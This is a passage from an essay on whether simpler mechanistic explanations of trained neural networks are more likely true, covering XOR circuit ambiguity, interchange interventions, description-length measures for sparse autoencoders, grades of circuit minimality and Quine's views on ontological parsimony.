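# Is the simplest explanation of a trained model more likely to be true?

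## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain, step by step, how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Training on data sets the weights, and the result is a trained model. A mechanistic explanation is a claim about which internal steps produce a behaviour and which parts of the network carry them out. Here, "behaviour" means the network's outputs for a stated set of inputs.

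Researchers often find that more than one explanation fits everything they have seen a network do, and they tend to pick the simplest. Philosophers call this preference Ockham's razor, after the 14th-century philosopher William of Ockham, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* traces it back as far as Aristotle. Nobody has settled what justifies it. The biologist Francis Crick thought the razor useful in physics but dangerous in biology, where he saw no reason to expect simplicity. A trained network is a human artefact whose inner workings nobody designed, so it isn't obvious whether Crick's warning about biology applies to it.

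### A network that computes XOR

XOR is the logical function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations of how they compute XOR. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and a single output. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

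The neurons are components, meaning parts of the network that an explanation can name. A circuit is a subset of the components and connections that, according to some explanation, produces the behaviour. Researchers usually require two things of a circuit, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes as necessity (removing the circuit should reduce performance) and sufficiency (the circuit alone should reproduce the behaviour). Méloux and colleagues tested sufficiency by deleting everything outside a candidate circuit and checking whether the remainder still computed XOR.

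One circuit that passed keeps two neurons from each hidden layer. To find out what these four neurons do, Méloux and colleagues treated high activations as 1 and low ones as 0 and looked for logic gates that fit. In the first layer they found NAND, which is false only when both inputs are true, and NOR, which is true only when both are false. On one reading of the second layer, one neuron (SAME) is on when the inputs match and the other (DIFFERENT) is on when they differ.

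| Inputs | NAND | NOR | SAME | DIFFERENT | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network could get from there to its output in at least two ways. The output may just copy DIFFERENT, which gives an algorithm with three gates (NAND, NOR and DIFFERENT) that doesn't use SAME. Or the output may be on when DIFFERENT is on and SAME is off, which takes five gates. Since SAME and DIFFERENT are always opposite, both algorithms give the right output on every input. They are two of the 24 readings that Méloux and colleagues list for this one circuit, and the full count of competing explanations, given later, is far larger. This ambiguity seems to persist in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of it in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and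 *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures it in three families of pre-trained language models.

Philosophers of science call this situation underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible theories. This case is unusual because anyone with the network can read and overwrite every weight and activation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what would be left to do if we had that kind of access to a brain, and note that several generations of philosophers and cognitive scientists expected a great deal to be left. That expectation has proved correct for networks, where we do have such access.

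The remaining doubt is about which higher-level description of the parts is correct. For example, the SAME neuron's activations are known exactly, but whether it should be called SAME depends on where one draws the line between high and low. The list from Méloux and colleagues puts that line at 0.151. If the line were moved to 0.397, the neuron would count as on only when both inputs are true, even though its activations had not changed. The weights may not settle the last step, from SAME to the output, either. A weight of exactly zero between them would show that the output ignores SAME. If the weight is small but not zero, one still has to decide whether SAME belongs in the algorithm, even though the arithmetic is known exactly.

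### Interventions and causal abstraction

An intervention is an experiment in which researchers set some of a network's internal values and observe the effect. The crudest kind is ablation, which removes a component or replaces its activity with an uninformative value. Ablation does little to distinguish the two XOR algorithms. If SAME is held at 0, the network should still compute XOR under either algorithm, because nothing depends on SAME in the three-gate algorithm, and SAME matters only when it is on in the five-gate algorithm.

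In an interchange intervention, the experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activation of a chosen neuron. The experimenter then runs the network on a different input, the base, replaces that neuron's activation with the recorded value, and observes the output. The copied value is one the network does produce, but on a different input.

Suppose the base is (1, 1), the source is (0, 1), and the swapped neuron is DIFFERENT. The swap turns DIFFERENT on. If the output just copies DIFFERENT, it will flip from 0 to 1. If the five-gate algorithm is right, the output will stay at 0, because SAME is still on from the base input and blocks it. So this experiment can distinguish two algorithms that give the same output on every ordinary input.

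Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps whose outcome the algorithm predicts correctly. Two binary inputs have four possible combinations, which give 16 ordered pairs of base and source. The XOR algorithms make different predictions for four of these pairs, those where the source inputs differ and the base inputs match. If the network combines both neurons, the five-gate algorithm scores 100% for DIFFERENT and the three-gate algorithm scores 75%. If the network copies instead, the scores are reversed. An algorithm whose last step is wrong still scores 75% here, so a score like that means little unless we know what a wrong rival algorithm would score.

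A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when the match is complete, meaning that interventions on the algorithm always have the same outcome as the corresponding interventions on the network. Geiger and colleagues give a hand-built example, a network with four inputs, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output, or thirteen values in all. Its task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm has only seven variables: the four inputs, a check on whether the first two are equal, a check on whether the last two are equal, and a final step that compares the results. Each check corresponds to a pair of neurons in the first hidden layer and is true when their activations are equal. Nothing in the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer. An abstraction can leave out any amount of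 detail, as long as what it keeps responds to interventions as the network does.

Perfect abstractions are unlikely in networks that have learned complicated tasks, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) notes, so papers report the accuracy as a percentage. Many of them treat it as a measure of faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the network does. An explanation can be faithful to a network's outputs without being faithful to its internal steps, and this must be true of at least one of the two XOR algorithms. Even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm fits, since Méloux and colleagues found more than one with perfect accuracy in the same small network. They use a term from statistics and say the explanation was not identifiable, meaning that the evidence and the stated criteria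 failed to single one out.

### Four things "prefer the simpler" can mean

A researcher who has not run any swaps might settle on the three-gate algorithm because it is simpler. Defining simplicity is a separate problem, but for now three gates can count as simpler than five. She could be claiming several different things.

The strongest claim is that the three-gate algorithm is more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, make this kind of claim for mechanistic interpretability. They count simplicity among the "explanatory virtues", by which they mean truth-conducive properties, ones that make an explanation more likely to be true, other things being equal.

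She might instead say that choosing the simpler explanation has worked before. Einstein defended his faith in mathematically simple laws by appealing to experience so far. Someone can accept this kind of defence, and expect the rule to keep working in new cases, without knowing why it works.

She might also expect the simpler algorithm to predict better, especially on untested inputs. Geiger and colleagues tentatively suggest this. Researchers see only a small sample of what a network does, and they may predict the rest better if, as a rule, they ascribe simpler algorithms to networks.

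Finally, she may only mean that three gates are easier to work with than five. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in interpretability, cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, so a correct explanation with too many parts may not help its readers understand the model.

The XOR network shows why one of these claims doesn't establish another. The three-gate algorithm is easier to use whatever the network does, so its ease of use is no evidence about the last step. Correct predictions on ordinary inputs don't settle the matter either, because both algorithms are right on all of those inputs and at least one is wrong about the mechanism.

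An explanation that is strictly false can also predict better than a true one. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that behaves almost exactly as a simple algorithm would but mishandles one case. The algorithm matches the network perfectly only if an exception is added for that case, so strictly speaking the network doesn't implement the simple version. The simple version might still better predict what the network will do later, for instance if the larger system around it treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it.

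Suppose that the algorithm with fewer gates had turned out to be right in nine out of ten earlier networks. That would be a reason to bet on the three-gate algorithm here, provided that this network resembles the earlier ones in whatever made the rule succeed. It also matters how people checked the earlier algorithms. If they tested them only against ordinary inputs, the record supports using the rule to predict outputs but is not evidence about internal steps.

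The researcher could leave SAME out of her explanation in two ways, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes as an "agnostic" and an "atheistic" razor. With the agnostic razor, she omits SAME because nothing she has observed requires it, but stays neutral on whether it does anything. With the atheistic razor, she asserts that the output ignores SAME. The interchange intervention above could refute only that assertion. Neutrality is much easier to justify, but it leaves open how the network computes XOR.

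### What would make an explanation true

Researchers have two quite different things in mind when they call a mechanistic explanation true.

On a realist reading, the explanation is true if the network implements the algorithm it describes, and causal abstraction is the standard way to define "implements". *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) says the method is meant to determine how a network does achieve its behaviour, as opposed to how it might. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. For a realist, there is a fact about whether the XOR network's output copies one neuron or combines two, and the three-gate algorithm describes it correctly or incorrectly regardless of anyone's purposes.

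The realist has to say which matchings between network and algorithm are allowed. Researchers seldom find one variable per neuron, and they often have to re-describe a layer, for instance by rotating its space of activations, before they can find the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a class of permitted re-descriptions. They discuss a theorem showing that, with no limits on re-description and under fairly mild conditions, every network implements every algorithm that solves its task. They are willing to keep a definition without limits, but add that many true claims of implementation will then explain very little.

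The pragmatic reading starts from the questions someone wants answered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network and asks its users to declare three things: which questions matter and how much (μ), which kinds of explanation are admissible, and how to measure a wrong answer (D). The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over the chosen questions,

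L(e) = average over questions q drawn from μ of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

and e is true, in the only sense this reading needs, when the error is zero. People are free to choose the questions. Once they have chosen, which explanation does best is an objective matter.

If the only questions are "what does the network output on each of the four inputs?", both XOR algorithms have zero error and both count as true. Méloux and colleagues note that a pragmatist can accept this, since explanations may be useful for prediction or control without being unique. Once we add the 16 swaps of DIFFERENT to the questions, the two algorithms can no longer both be right. If those swaps are the only questions, all equally weighted, and each wrong answer has a loss of 1, L(e) is exactly one minus the interchange-intervention accuracy. A realist and a pragmatist can thus run the same experiment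 and report the same number, but interpret it differently. The realist takes a perfect score as evidence of what the network is computing, though it is conclusive only if it rules out rival algorithms. The pragmatist takes it to show that the algorithm can be relied on for questions of that kind.

How much a preference for simplicity must achieve depends on how we read "true". If a true explanation is one that answers the chosen questions correctly, and those questions cover inputs nobody has tried, then "more likely to be true" and "will predict better" mean nearly the same thing. For a realist they differ, because an algorithm might predict every future output correctly and still be wrong about what SAME is doing.

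## What makes one explanation simpler than another

So far, an explanation with three gates has counted as simpler than one with five because it has fewer gates. But there are other ways to compare explanations, and even counting requires deciding what to count.

In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis distinguished qualitative from quantitative parsimony. A theory has qualitative parsimony if it keeps down the number of fundamentally different kinds of thing, and quantitative parsimony if it keeps down the number of things of each kind. Lewis thought qualitative parsimony was a merit but saw no presumption in favour of quantitative parsimony. Suppose one explanation of a language model cites twenty attention heads (components that move information between words) that all do the same job, while a rival cites four heads that do four different jobs. If each job counts as a kind, Lewis's view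 favours the explanation with twenty heads.

Daniel Nolan (1997), in *Quantitative Parsimony*, defended counting individual things as well as kinds. His main example is the neutrino. Energy seemed to go missing when certain atomic nuclei decayed, and physicists proposed that one unseen particle carried it off. Ten smaller particles of a single kind, each with a tenth of the energy, would have fitted those measurements equally well. Nolan thinks physicists were right to assume only one.

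The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two principles of simplicity. The anti-superfluity principle is to drop anything that explains nothing, and the anti-quantity principle is to prefer fewer things even when each explains something. None of the ten small particles is superfluous, so only the anti-quantity principle counts against them. Similarly, SAME blocks the output in the XOR network's five-gate algorithm, so a researcher can't dismiss it as superfluous. To prefer three gates, she needs the anti-quantity principle, which is harder to defend because the usual argument against superfluous posits, that no data support them, doesn't apply to a posit that helps explain the data.

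Elegance of statement is a separate matter from either count. The equation r = a describes a circle in one coordinate system and x² + y² = a² describes the same circle in another. The first is shorter, but both describe exactly the same thing. (Quine drew a related line between a theory's ontology, what it takes to exist, and its ideology, the ideas it has the means to express.)

### Three measures of simplicity

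Ayonrinde and Jaburi bring several of these ideas together in their Explanatory Virtues Framework, a list of properties for comparing mechanistic explanations. They draw it from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. They rate three virtues as the most important for choosing between explanations: simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that were not available when someone devised the explanation) and being hard to vary. They then give three measures of simplicity, and on each of them a lower value is better:

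- Parsimony is the number of entities the explanation posits.
- Conciseness, or description length, is the number of bits needed to state the explanation to someone who already has the background theory.
- Complexity, or program length, is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take parsimony from Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), *From Probability to Consilience*, a paper on how people judge explanations. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's definition is broader and covers "elements, parameters, or principles". An explanation can have fewer of one of these without having fewer of the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that it is often unclear what counts as an entity, and that counting entities treats a very complicated one the same as a very simple one. In their scoring rubric, they call parsimony a weak form of simplicity and reserve the top mark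 for methods that use one of the other two measures.

The measures can rank the same two explanations differently, as a made-up case shows. Explanation A names three components of a network. Each follows its own rule, which takes 20 bits to state, and has a location that takes 4 bits to specify (enough to pick one place out of 16). Explanation B names five components that all follow one 20-bit rule.

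| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 3 | 5 |
| Different rules | 3 | 1 |
| Bits for the rules | 60 | 20 |
| Bits for the locations | 12 | 20 |
| Description length | 72 | 40 |

A has fewer things, while B has fewer kinds of thing. If a rule takes r bits to describe and a location takes l bits, A takes 3r + 3l bits and B takes r + 5l, so B has the shorter description whenever r is greater than l. If B's five locations were evenly spaced, its program length might be lower still, because a program could generate them from a starting point and a step. No algorithm can compute program length in general, so researchers who want a number usually fix a code and measure description length.

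The choice of measure also affects the framework's other virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit to it improves the score

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability E gives to the observed data and k is "some complexity measure". Suppose the logarithm is to base 2 and someone proposes adding a component with its own rule to explanation A. If k is description length, the addition costs 24 bits, and is an improvement only if it makes the data about 17 million times more probable. If k is the number of entities, the addition costs one unit and only has to more than double the probability.

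### Whether the framework shows that simplicity indicates truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give little support for their claim that virtues like simplicity indicate truth. They refer readers to Samuel Schindler's book *Theoretical Virtues in Science* for the argument that such virtues tend to lead to truth, cite Richard Swinburne's view that simplicity can be evidence of truth, and hope that the reader will agree. Their example compares an Earth-centred system with many epicycles to a Sun-centred one with elliptical orbits (which they credit to Copernicus, though the ellipses were Kepler's). They say that both could fit the data and that we should prefer the second because of Ockham's razor, but the example doesn't show why we should trust the razor.

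*A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) reports that Bas van Fraassen classed simplicity and mathematical elegance as pragmatic virtues, which give people reasons to prefer a theory regardless of whether it is true. Wojtowicz and DeDeo place simplicity in the prior, the probability an explanation has before the data come in, but this doesn't explain why simple explanations should start out more probable.

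Even if simpler explanations are more likely to be true, we can't use the framework to decide what to believe about A and B. One has fewer entities and the other has a shorter description, and the framework has no rule for how much each advantage should count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that which measure of simplicity is right for interpretability is an open question.

One of their own examples suggests that some of the value of simplicity has nothing to do with truth. They call the complete record of the network's arithmetic on an input the "straightforward explanation" of its output. They score this record as accurate, precise and falsifiable, but say it falls short as an explanation because it isn't simple. Since the record is true, its shortcoming can't be that it is false. They can fairly reply that simplicity indicates truth only when other things are equal, but that narrower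 claim still needs a separate argument.

### Simplicity depends on the language

Each rule in explanations A and B takes 20 bits to state, but that number depends on the language used. If the listener already has a list of eight standard rules that includes all the ones we need, picking a rule takes only 3 bits. A then takes 3 × (3 + 4) = 21 bits and B takes 3 + 5 × 4 = 23 bits, so A is now the shorter explanation, although both still describe the network in the same way.

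The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the best-known example of this problem. An object is "grue" if someone first observes it before some future time t and it is green, or first observes it after t and it is blue. It is "bleen" if the colours are swapped. Every emerald observed so far fits two hypotheses: that all emeralds are green, and that emeralds first observed before t are green while the rest are blue. The first seems much simpler, since it doesn't mention t. But a speaker whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would state the second as "all emeralds are grue" and would need to mention t to state the first, so they would judge the second simpler on the same evidence.

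A researcher could easily define a label that means "responds to French" for every text tried so far and "responds to German" for every other text. In a language with that label as a basic word, the odd hypothesis that the label describes a neuron is shorter than the hypothesis that the neuron responds to French.

Program length seems to offer a way out, because of a result known as the invariance theorem. For any two universal programming languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

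|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in U. The reason is that someone can write, once, a program in V that runs programs written in U. Putting this interpreter in front of any U program gives a V program for the same object, and the extra cost is the length of the interpreter whatever the object is. Some enthusiasts have concluded that program length solves the problem of measuring simplicity.

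The constant doesn't depend on x, but it can be large. If A is longer than B in one language, the theorem guarantees that A will be longer in the other only if the gap is more than 2c, because changing languages could shorten A by c and lengthen B by c. The gap between 72 and 40 bits is 32, so the guarantee would require an interpreter shorter than 16 bits, or two characters of ordinary text. Interpreters between real programming languages are far longer than that. The choice between two ordinary languages may hardly matter for explanations that differ by millions of bits, but people want mechanistic explanations to be short, and the theorem rarely guarantees that the shorter of two short explanations will still be shorter in another language.

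Goodman and Lewis both offered reasons to privilege some vocabularies over others. Goodman answered his riddle by arguing that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", because people have used it in many more predictions. Lewis later argued that some properties are more natural than others, whatever language people speak. Goodman also tried to measure a theory's simplicity by how much its basic terms can express, counting less expressive sets of terms as simpler, but critics objected that the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems would probably rate as equally simple.

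Trained networks offer some more specific candidates for the vocabulary of an explanation. One is the network's own parts, such as neurons. Many networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes individual neurons from arbitrary mixtures of them. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which is why researchers re-describe layers. Another candidate is the variables an experimenter can intervene on separately, though this still requires a limit on the permitted re-descriptions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third, a vocabulary that matches the process that generated the activations.

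All of these can be reasonable, but each needs support from something other than simplicity. If a researcher picks a vocabulary because it makes her favourite explanation short, that explanation's shortness is not evidence that it is true. She does better to choose the vocabulary before comparing explanations, then check whether they rank the same way in another, equally defensible vocabulary.

### From sparsity to description length in sparse autoencoders

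Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have had to make this choice in practice. An SAE is a small network that approximates another network's activations as a weighted sum of "features", which are directions in the space of activations. It has a dictionary of D features and switches on a few of them for each input. L0 is the number it switches on, usually averaged over inputs. Researchers want low reconstruction error and sparsity, meaning a low L0. They also choose D, which, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, is distinct from the unknown number of features in the original network.

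Sparsity alone is a poor guide to simplicity because a larger dictionary usually allows a lower L0. In the extreme case, the dictionary is a lookup table with a separate entry for every activation pattern in the data, so L0 is 1 but the dictionary explains nothing.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing by description length instead, and called the results MDL-SAEs, after the minimum description length principle. They imagine sending the activations to a friend by way of the SAE. For each active feature the sender has to transmit which feature it is, which takes log₂ D bits, and how strong it is, which takes B bits. The cost for one input is then at most about

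L0 × (B + log₂ D).

A larger dictionary makes the description longer, because it takes more bits to identify each feature. For a publicly available SAE trained on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, L0 is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, which gives 1,405 bits for each token (a word or piece of a word). Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues put the lookup table at 13,993 bits, but this seems to be a mistake. Their formula gives 7 bits for the strength plus about 1,999 to pick out the entry, or roughly 2,006. The SAE's description is still shorter than both extremes, but the lookup table's is only about 1.4 times as long, rather than ten times. The comparison favors the SAE because it recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two methods lose nothing. The comparison also leaves out the bits needed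 to send the dictionary, which favors the lookup table because its dictionary would be enormous.

The experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The researchers trained SAEs of many widths and sparsities, kept those with about the same reconstruction error (a mean squared error of 0.0150), and compared their description lengths after rounding the feature strengths to roughly 5 bits, which barely changed the error. Narrow SAEs with many active features had long descriptions because there were many strengths to send, and their features looked like small fragments or points. Very wide SAEs with few active features had long descriptions because identifying each active feature took many bits, and their features looked like whole memorised digits. The SAE with the shortest description was in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

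Strokes are an appealing way to break up digits, but Ayonrinde and colleagues judged this by eye. The SAEs were trained on pictures, so there was no network whose workings the strokes could describe correctly or incorrectly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that choosing a dictionary by description length avoids two kinds of useless dictionary, but very little evidence that shorter descriptions are truer. The paper does not guarantee that an SAE's features are the true ones.

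It also offers a simple model of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks up a feature that a smaller one kept whole. Suppose two features, P and Q, are each present in 10% of inputs. An SAE can learn one direction for each, or it can learn three directions, for "P only", "Q only" and "both", of which at most one is ever active. If P and Q ever occur together, the three-way split is always sparser (it has a lower average L0), but its description length is not always shorter. The description length of a feature present with probability p is the entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The figures below apply the paper's formulas to two cases.

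| How often P and Q occur together | Average L0, two features | Average L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 9% of inputs (strongly linked) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

When P and Q are independent, minimizing description length keeps them as two features. When they nearly always occur together, giving the combination its own entry shortens the description. The table also shows that an entity count can be ambiguous. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class sparsity as a form of parsimony, and splitting reduces the number of features active at once, but it increases the number in the dictionary.

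If P and Q always occur together, a single merged feature takes 0.47 bits and two separate ones take 0.94, so the merged feature gives the shorter description even if the network computes P and Q differently and uses them for different things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such features without further assumptions, and concludes that nobody should regard an SAE as revealing "the" unique set of features.

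### What later work found

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that the move from sparsity to description length "solved" three problems: unwanted feature splitting, the choice of dictionary width, and the lack of a unique explanation. The original paper, which shares an author with theirs, claims only that description length can reduce unwanted splitting. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) objects that the method compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. Changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error, so researchers can't use the method to choose an L0 for a given width, which they often need to do.

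Ordinary SAEs also have a uniqueness problem. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that dictionaries of the same kind, trained on the language model Pythia-160M from different random starting points, agree only in part. With about 32 features active, pairs of dictionaries scored 0.82 for one standard type of SAE and 0.78 for another, on a measure where identical dictionaries score 1. These dictionaries were not chosen by description length, so the scores don't refute the claim about MDL-SAEs, but they show how much disagreement MDL-SAEs would need to remove.

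Work on feature splitting has tended to attribute it to the training objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives splitting from conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that, for a feature that occupies several dimensions, the standard sparsity penalty makes the compact solution unstable when the dictionary has spare capacity. If the objective does cause splitting, the number of features an SAE finds partly reflects how its designers defined simplicity.

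Fel and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the MDL-SAE paper, built dictionaries whose units are blocks of several directions instead of single directions. Each block can represent a whole curved surface of activations. They compared these dictionaries with SAEs on DINOv3, a large vision model, by adding up the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, give the position within each block, correct the remaining error and send the dictionary.

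Grouping directions into blocks shortens the description mainly by reducing the bits needed to specify which directions are active. With 1,000 blocks of three directions each and ten blocks active, specifying the active blocks takes log₂ of the number of ways to pick 10 from 1,000, or about 78 bits. An SAE that picks 30 directions freely from 3,000 needs about 239 bits. At an error of 20%, which tests suggested was good enough for classifying images, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every width and sparsity tried, and the best block size was between two and four.

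Fel and colleagues also looked at InceptionV1, an older image classifier with a well-known family of neurons that detect curves. SAEs had found many separate curve features, each for a narrow range of orientations, but a single block covered all the orientations. They conclude that the multiplicity comes from the SAE, not the network. The number of entities depends on whether we count directions or blocks, and description length gives a reason to count blocks. That reason is limited, because a short description of the activations doesn't establish that later layers use the block as a unit.

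Fel and colleagues' best evidence that blocks can be correct comes from artificial data with known ingredients. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each ingredient, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE. But they built those data from sums of curved surfaces, the structure that blocks assume. The result supports matching the vocabulary to the process that generated the data, but it doesn't show which process a real network uses.

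### Grades of minimal circuit

Researchers who look for circuits mostly count components, but "smallest" can still mean several things. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines four grades of minimality. Each starts from a pass-or-fail test of a circuit's faithfulness to the network. The test can be a proof that the circuit's outputs stay close to the network's throughout a continuous region of inputs.

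- A quasi-minimal circuit is faithful and has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- A locally minimal circuit is faithful, and removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
- A subset-minimal circuit is faithful, and removing any group of components makes it unfaithful.
- A cardinally minimal circuit is faithful, and no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

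Their example is a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ computes x₂, v₂ and v₃ each compute x₁, v₄ and v₅ each compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The network combines all six with XOR. Since XOR cancels anything that appears twice, the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful if the XOR of its components is x₂ on every input.

The full set of six is quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ changes the output, but it isn't locally minimal, because removing v₆ changes nothing. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is locally minimal because removing any one component breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which is faithful by itself. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂ and neither component is enough alone. Only {v₁} is cardinally minimal.

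Stronger grades of minimality generally take more computation to find. In a network with n components, a search can find a quasi-minimal circuit with on the order of log n faithfulness tests, while the procedure Hadad and colleagues give for a locally minimal one can take on the order of n². Checking every possible circuit to find the smallest would take 2ⁿ. So when a paper reports a "minimal" circuit, the grade of minimality it means may depend on how much computation was feasible.

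Subset-minimality also allows five circuits in this network: {v₁} and any pairing of v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. Cardinal minimality picks out {v₁}, the smallest faithful circuit, but {v₁} isn't a full account of how the network produces its output. It leaves out v₂, which the intact network needs to give the right answer. Removing v₂ from that network changes the output from x₂ to x₁ XOR x₂.

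## Quine on parsimony about what exists

In that toy network, v₂ clearly exists, and the only question is whether an explanation of the output should mention it. It is harder to say whether features exist. Anyone with access to a network can list its neurons and weights, but the list won't include any features, and two dictionaries for the same activations can contain very different numbers of them. So it is reasonable to ask whether features exist in the network or are only a way of describing its weights. The view that there are only weights is more economical, but it isn't obvious that economy about what exists is a reason to believe it.

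Willard Van Orman Quine (1908–2000) drew no sharp distinction between philosophy and empirical science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*. He thought we should decide what exists in much the same way as we decide what to believe in physics.

### Ontological commitment

*On What There Is* (Quine, 1948) begins with an old puzzle. If Pegasus doesn't exist, it is hard to see what "Pegasus does not exist" is about. One of Quine's imaginary opponents concludes that Pegasus must have some sort of being, as a possible horse that isn't actual.

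Quine avoids this conclusion with a method of paraphrase he took from Bertrand Russell. He replaces the name with a description, "the winged horse that was captured by Bellerophon". Let Wx mean "x is a winged horse that Bellerophon captured". "Pegasus exists" becomes

∃x (Wx, and for every y, if Wy then y = x),

or in English, "something is a winged horse that Bellerophon captured, and nothing else is". To deny this is to hold that either nothing fits the description or at least two things do. The denial is meaningful and true, and it contains no name that has to stand for something. If no good description is available, Quine is willing to invent a verb and speak of "the thing that pegasizes".

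Once names are gone, the only way left to claim that something exists is with a variable, the x in "there is an x such that". Under Quine's criterion of ontological commitment, a theory is therefore committed to exactly those things that its variables must range over for the theory to be true. His slogan is that to be is to be the value of a variable. For "some dogs are white" to be true, there must be white dogs, but whiteness itself need not exist. In "some zoological species are cross-fertile", "some" ranges over species, so anyone who accepts the sentence is committed to species, at least until they find a paraphrase that avoids them.

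The criterion only identifies what would have to exist for a theory to be true. Two biologists could agree that the sentence requires species and still disagree about whether species exist. Quine has a separate proposal for deciding what does exist. He says we accept an ontology (an inventory of what exists) for the same kind of reason we accept a scientific theory. If we are reasonable, we adopt "the simplest conceptual scheme" that fits our experience.

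The essay is also the source of Quine's much-quoted "taste for desert landscapes", which he presents as an aesthetic reaction to a universe crowded with merely possible things. He thinks a greater fault of this universe is that there seems to be no way to count such things. He asks whether the possible fat man in a doorway is the same as the possible bald man in that doorway, and how many possible men are standing there. If nothing could settle whether we have one thing or two, it is unclear what we are saying exists. This is an objection to things without clear identities, and it would apply even if there were only a few of them.

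### Ontology and ideology

A scheme that contains more things can still be simpler. Quine compares a scheme that contains only momentary sensations with one that also has physical objects. The first stays close to what we experience. The second adds pennies and tables, which go beyond any sensation, but it makes our overall account of experience much simpler because we can treat thousands of scattered glimpses as glimpses of one penny. Similarly, adding irrational numbers to the rational ones simplifies the laws of arithmetic. Quine admits that simplicity gives a "double or multiple standard" and recommends developing both schemes.

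A theory can be parsimonious in its ontology (what it says exists) or in its ideology (the ideas it can express), and reducing one can mean adding to the other. For example, getting rid of the name "Pegasus" may require a new verb, "pegasizes", that we can't define in other terms.

David Lewis accepted more entities in order to have fewer basic notions. He held that other possible worlds exist just as ours does, which let him define "possibly" as "in some world" instead of taking it as basic. Brenner, in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics*, recounts that Lewis accepted that this added greatly to his ontology and thought it was worth it. Quine preferred to attach "possibly" to whole sentences and thought that expanding the universe with possible objects would bring little progress. Both men wanted a simpler theory, but there is no agreed way to weigh fewer basic notions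 against more entities.

### Why Quine accepted sets

Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, points out that philosophers who reject abstract objects commonly follow Quine in assuming that we should do without them unless we need them. But Quine later stated that he had always accepted some abstract objects, particularly sets (collections treated as single objects), because he found them necessary in science and everyday talk.

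Philosophers call this line of thought the indispensability argument. Our best scientific theories use mathematics, and mathematics contains sentences like "there are prime numbers larger than a million", whose variables range over numbers. If we accept the theories and can't restate them without referring to numbers, we are committed to the existence of numbers. It would be inconsistent to rely on a theory in physics and then deny that the things it requires exist.

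Everyday language provides examples too. Huemer mentions one that Quine conceded, "Some critics admire nobody but one another." The sentence isn't about any particular critic. A natural way to spell it out is

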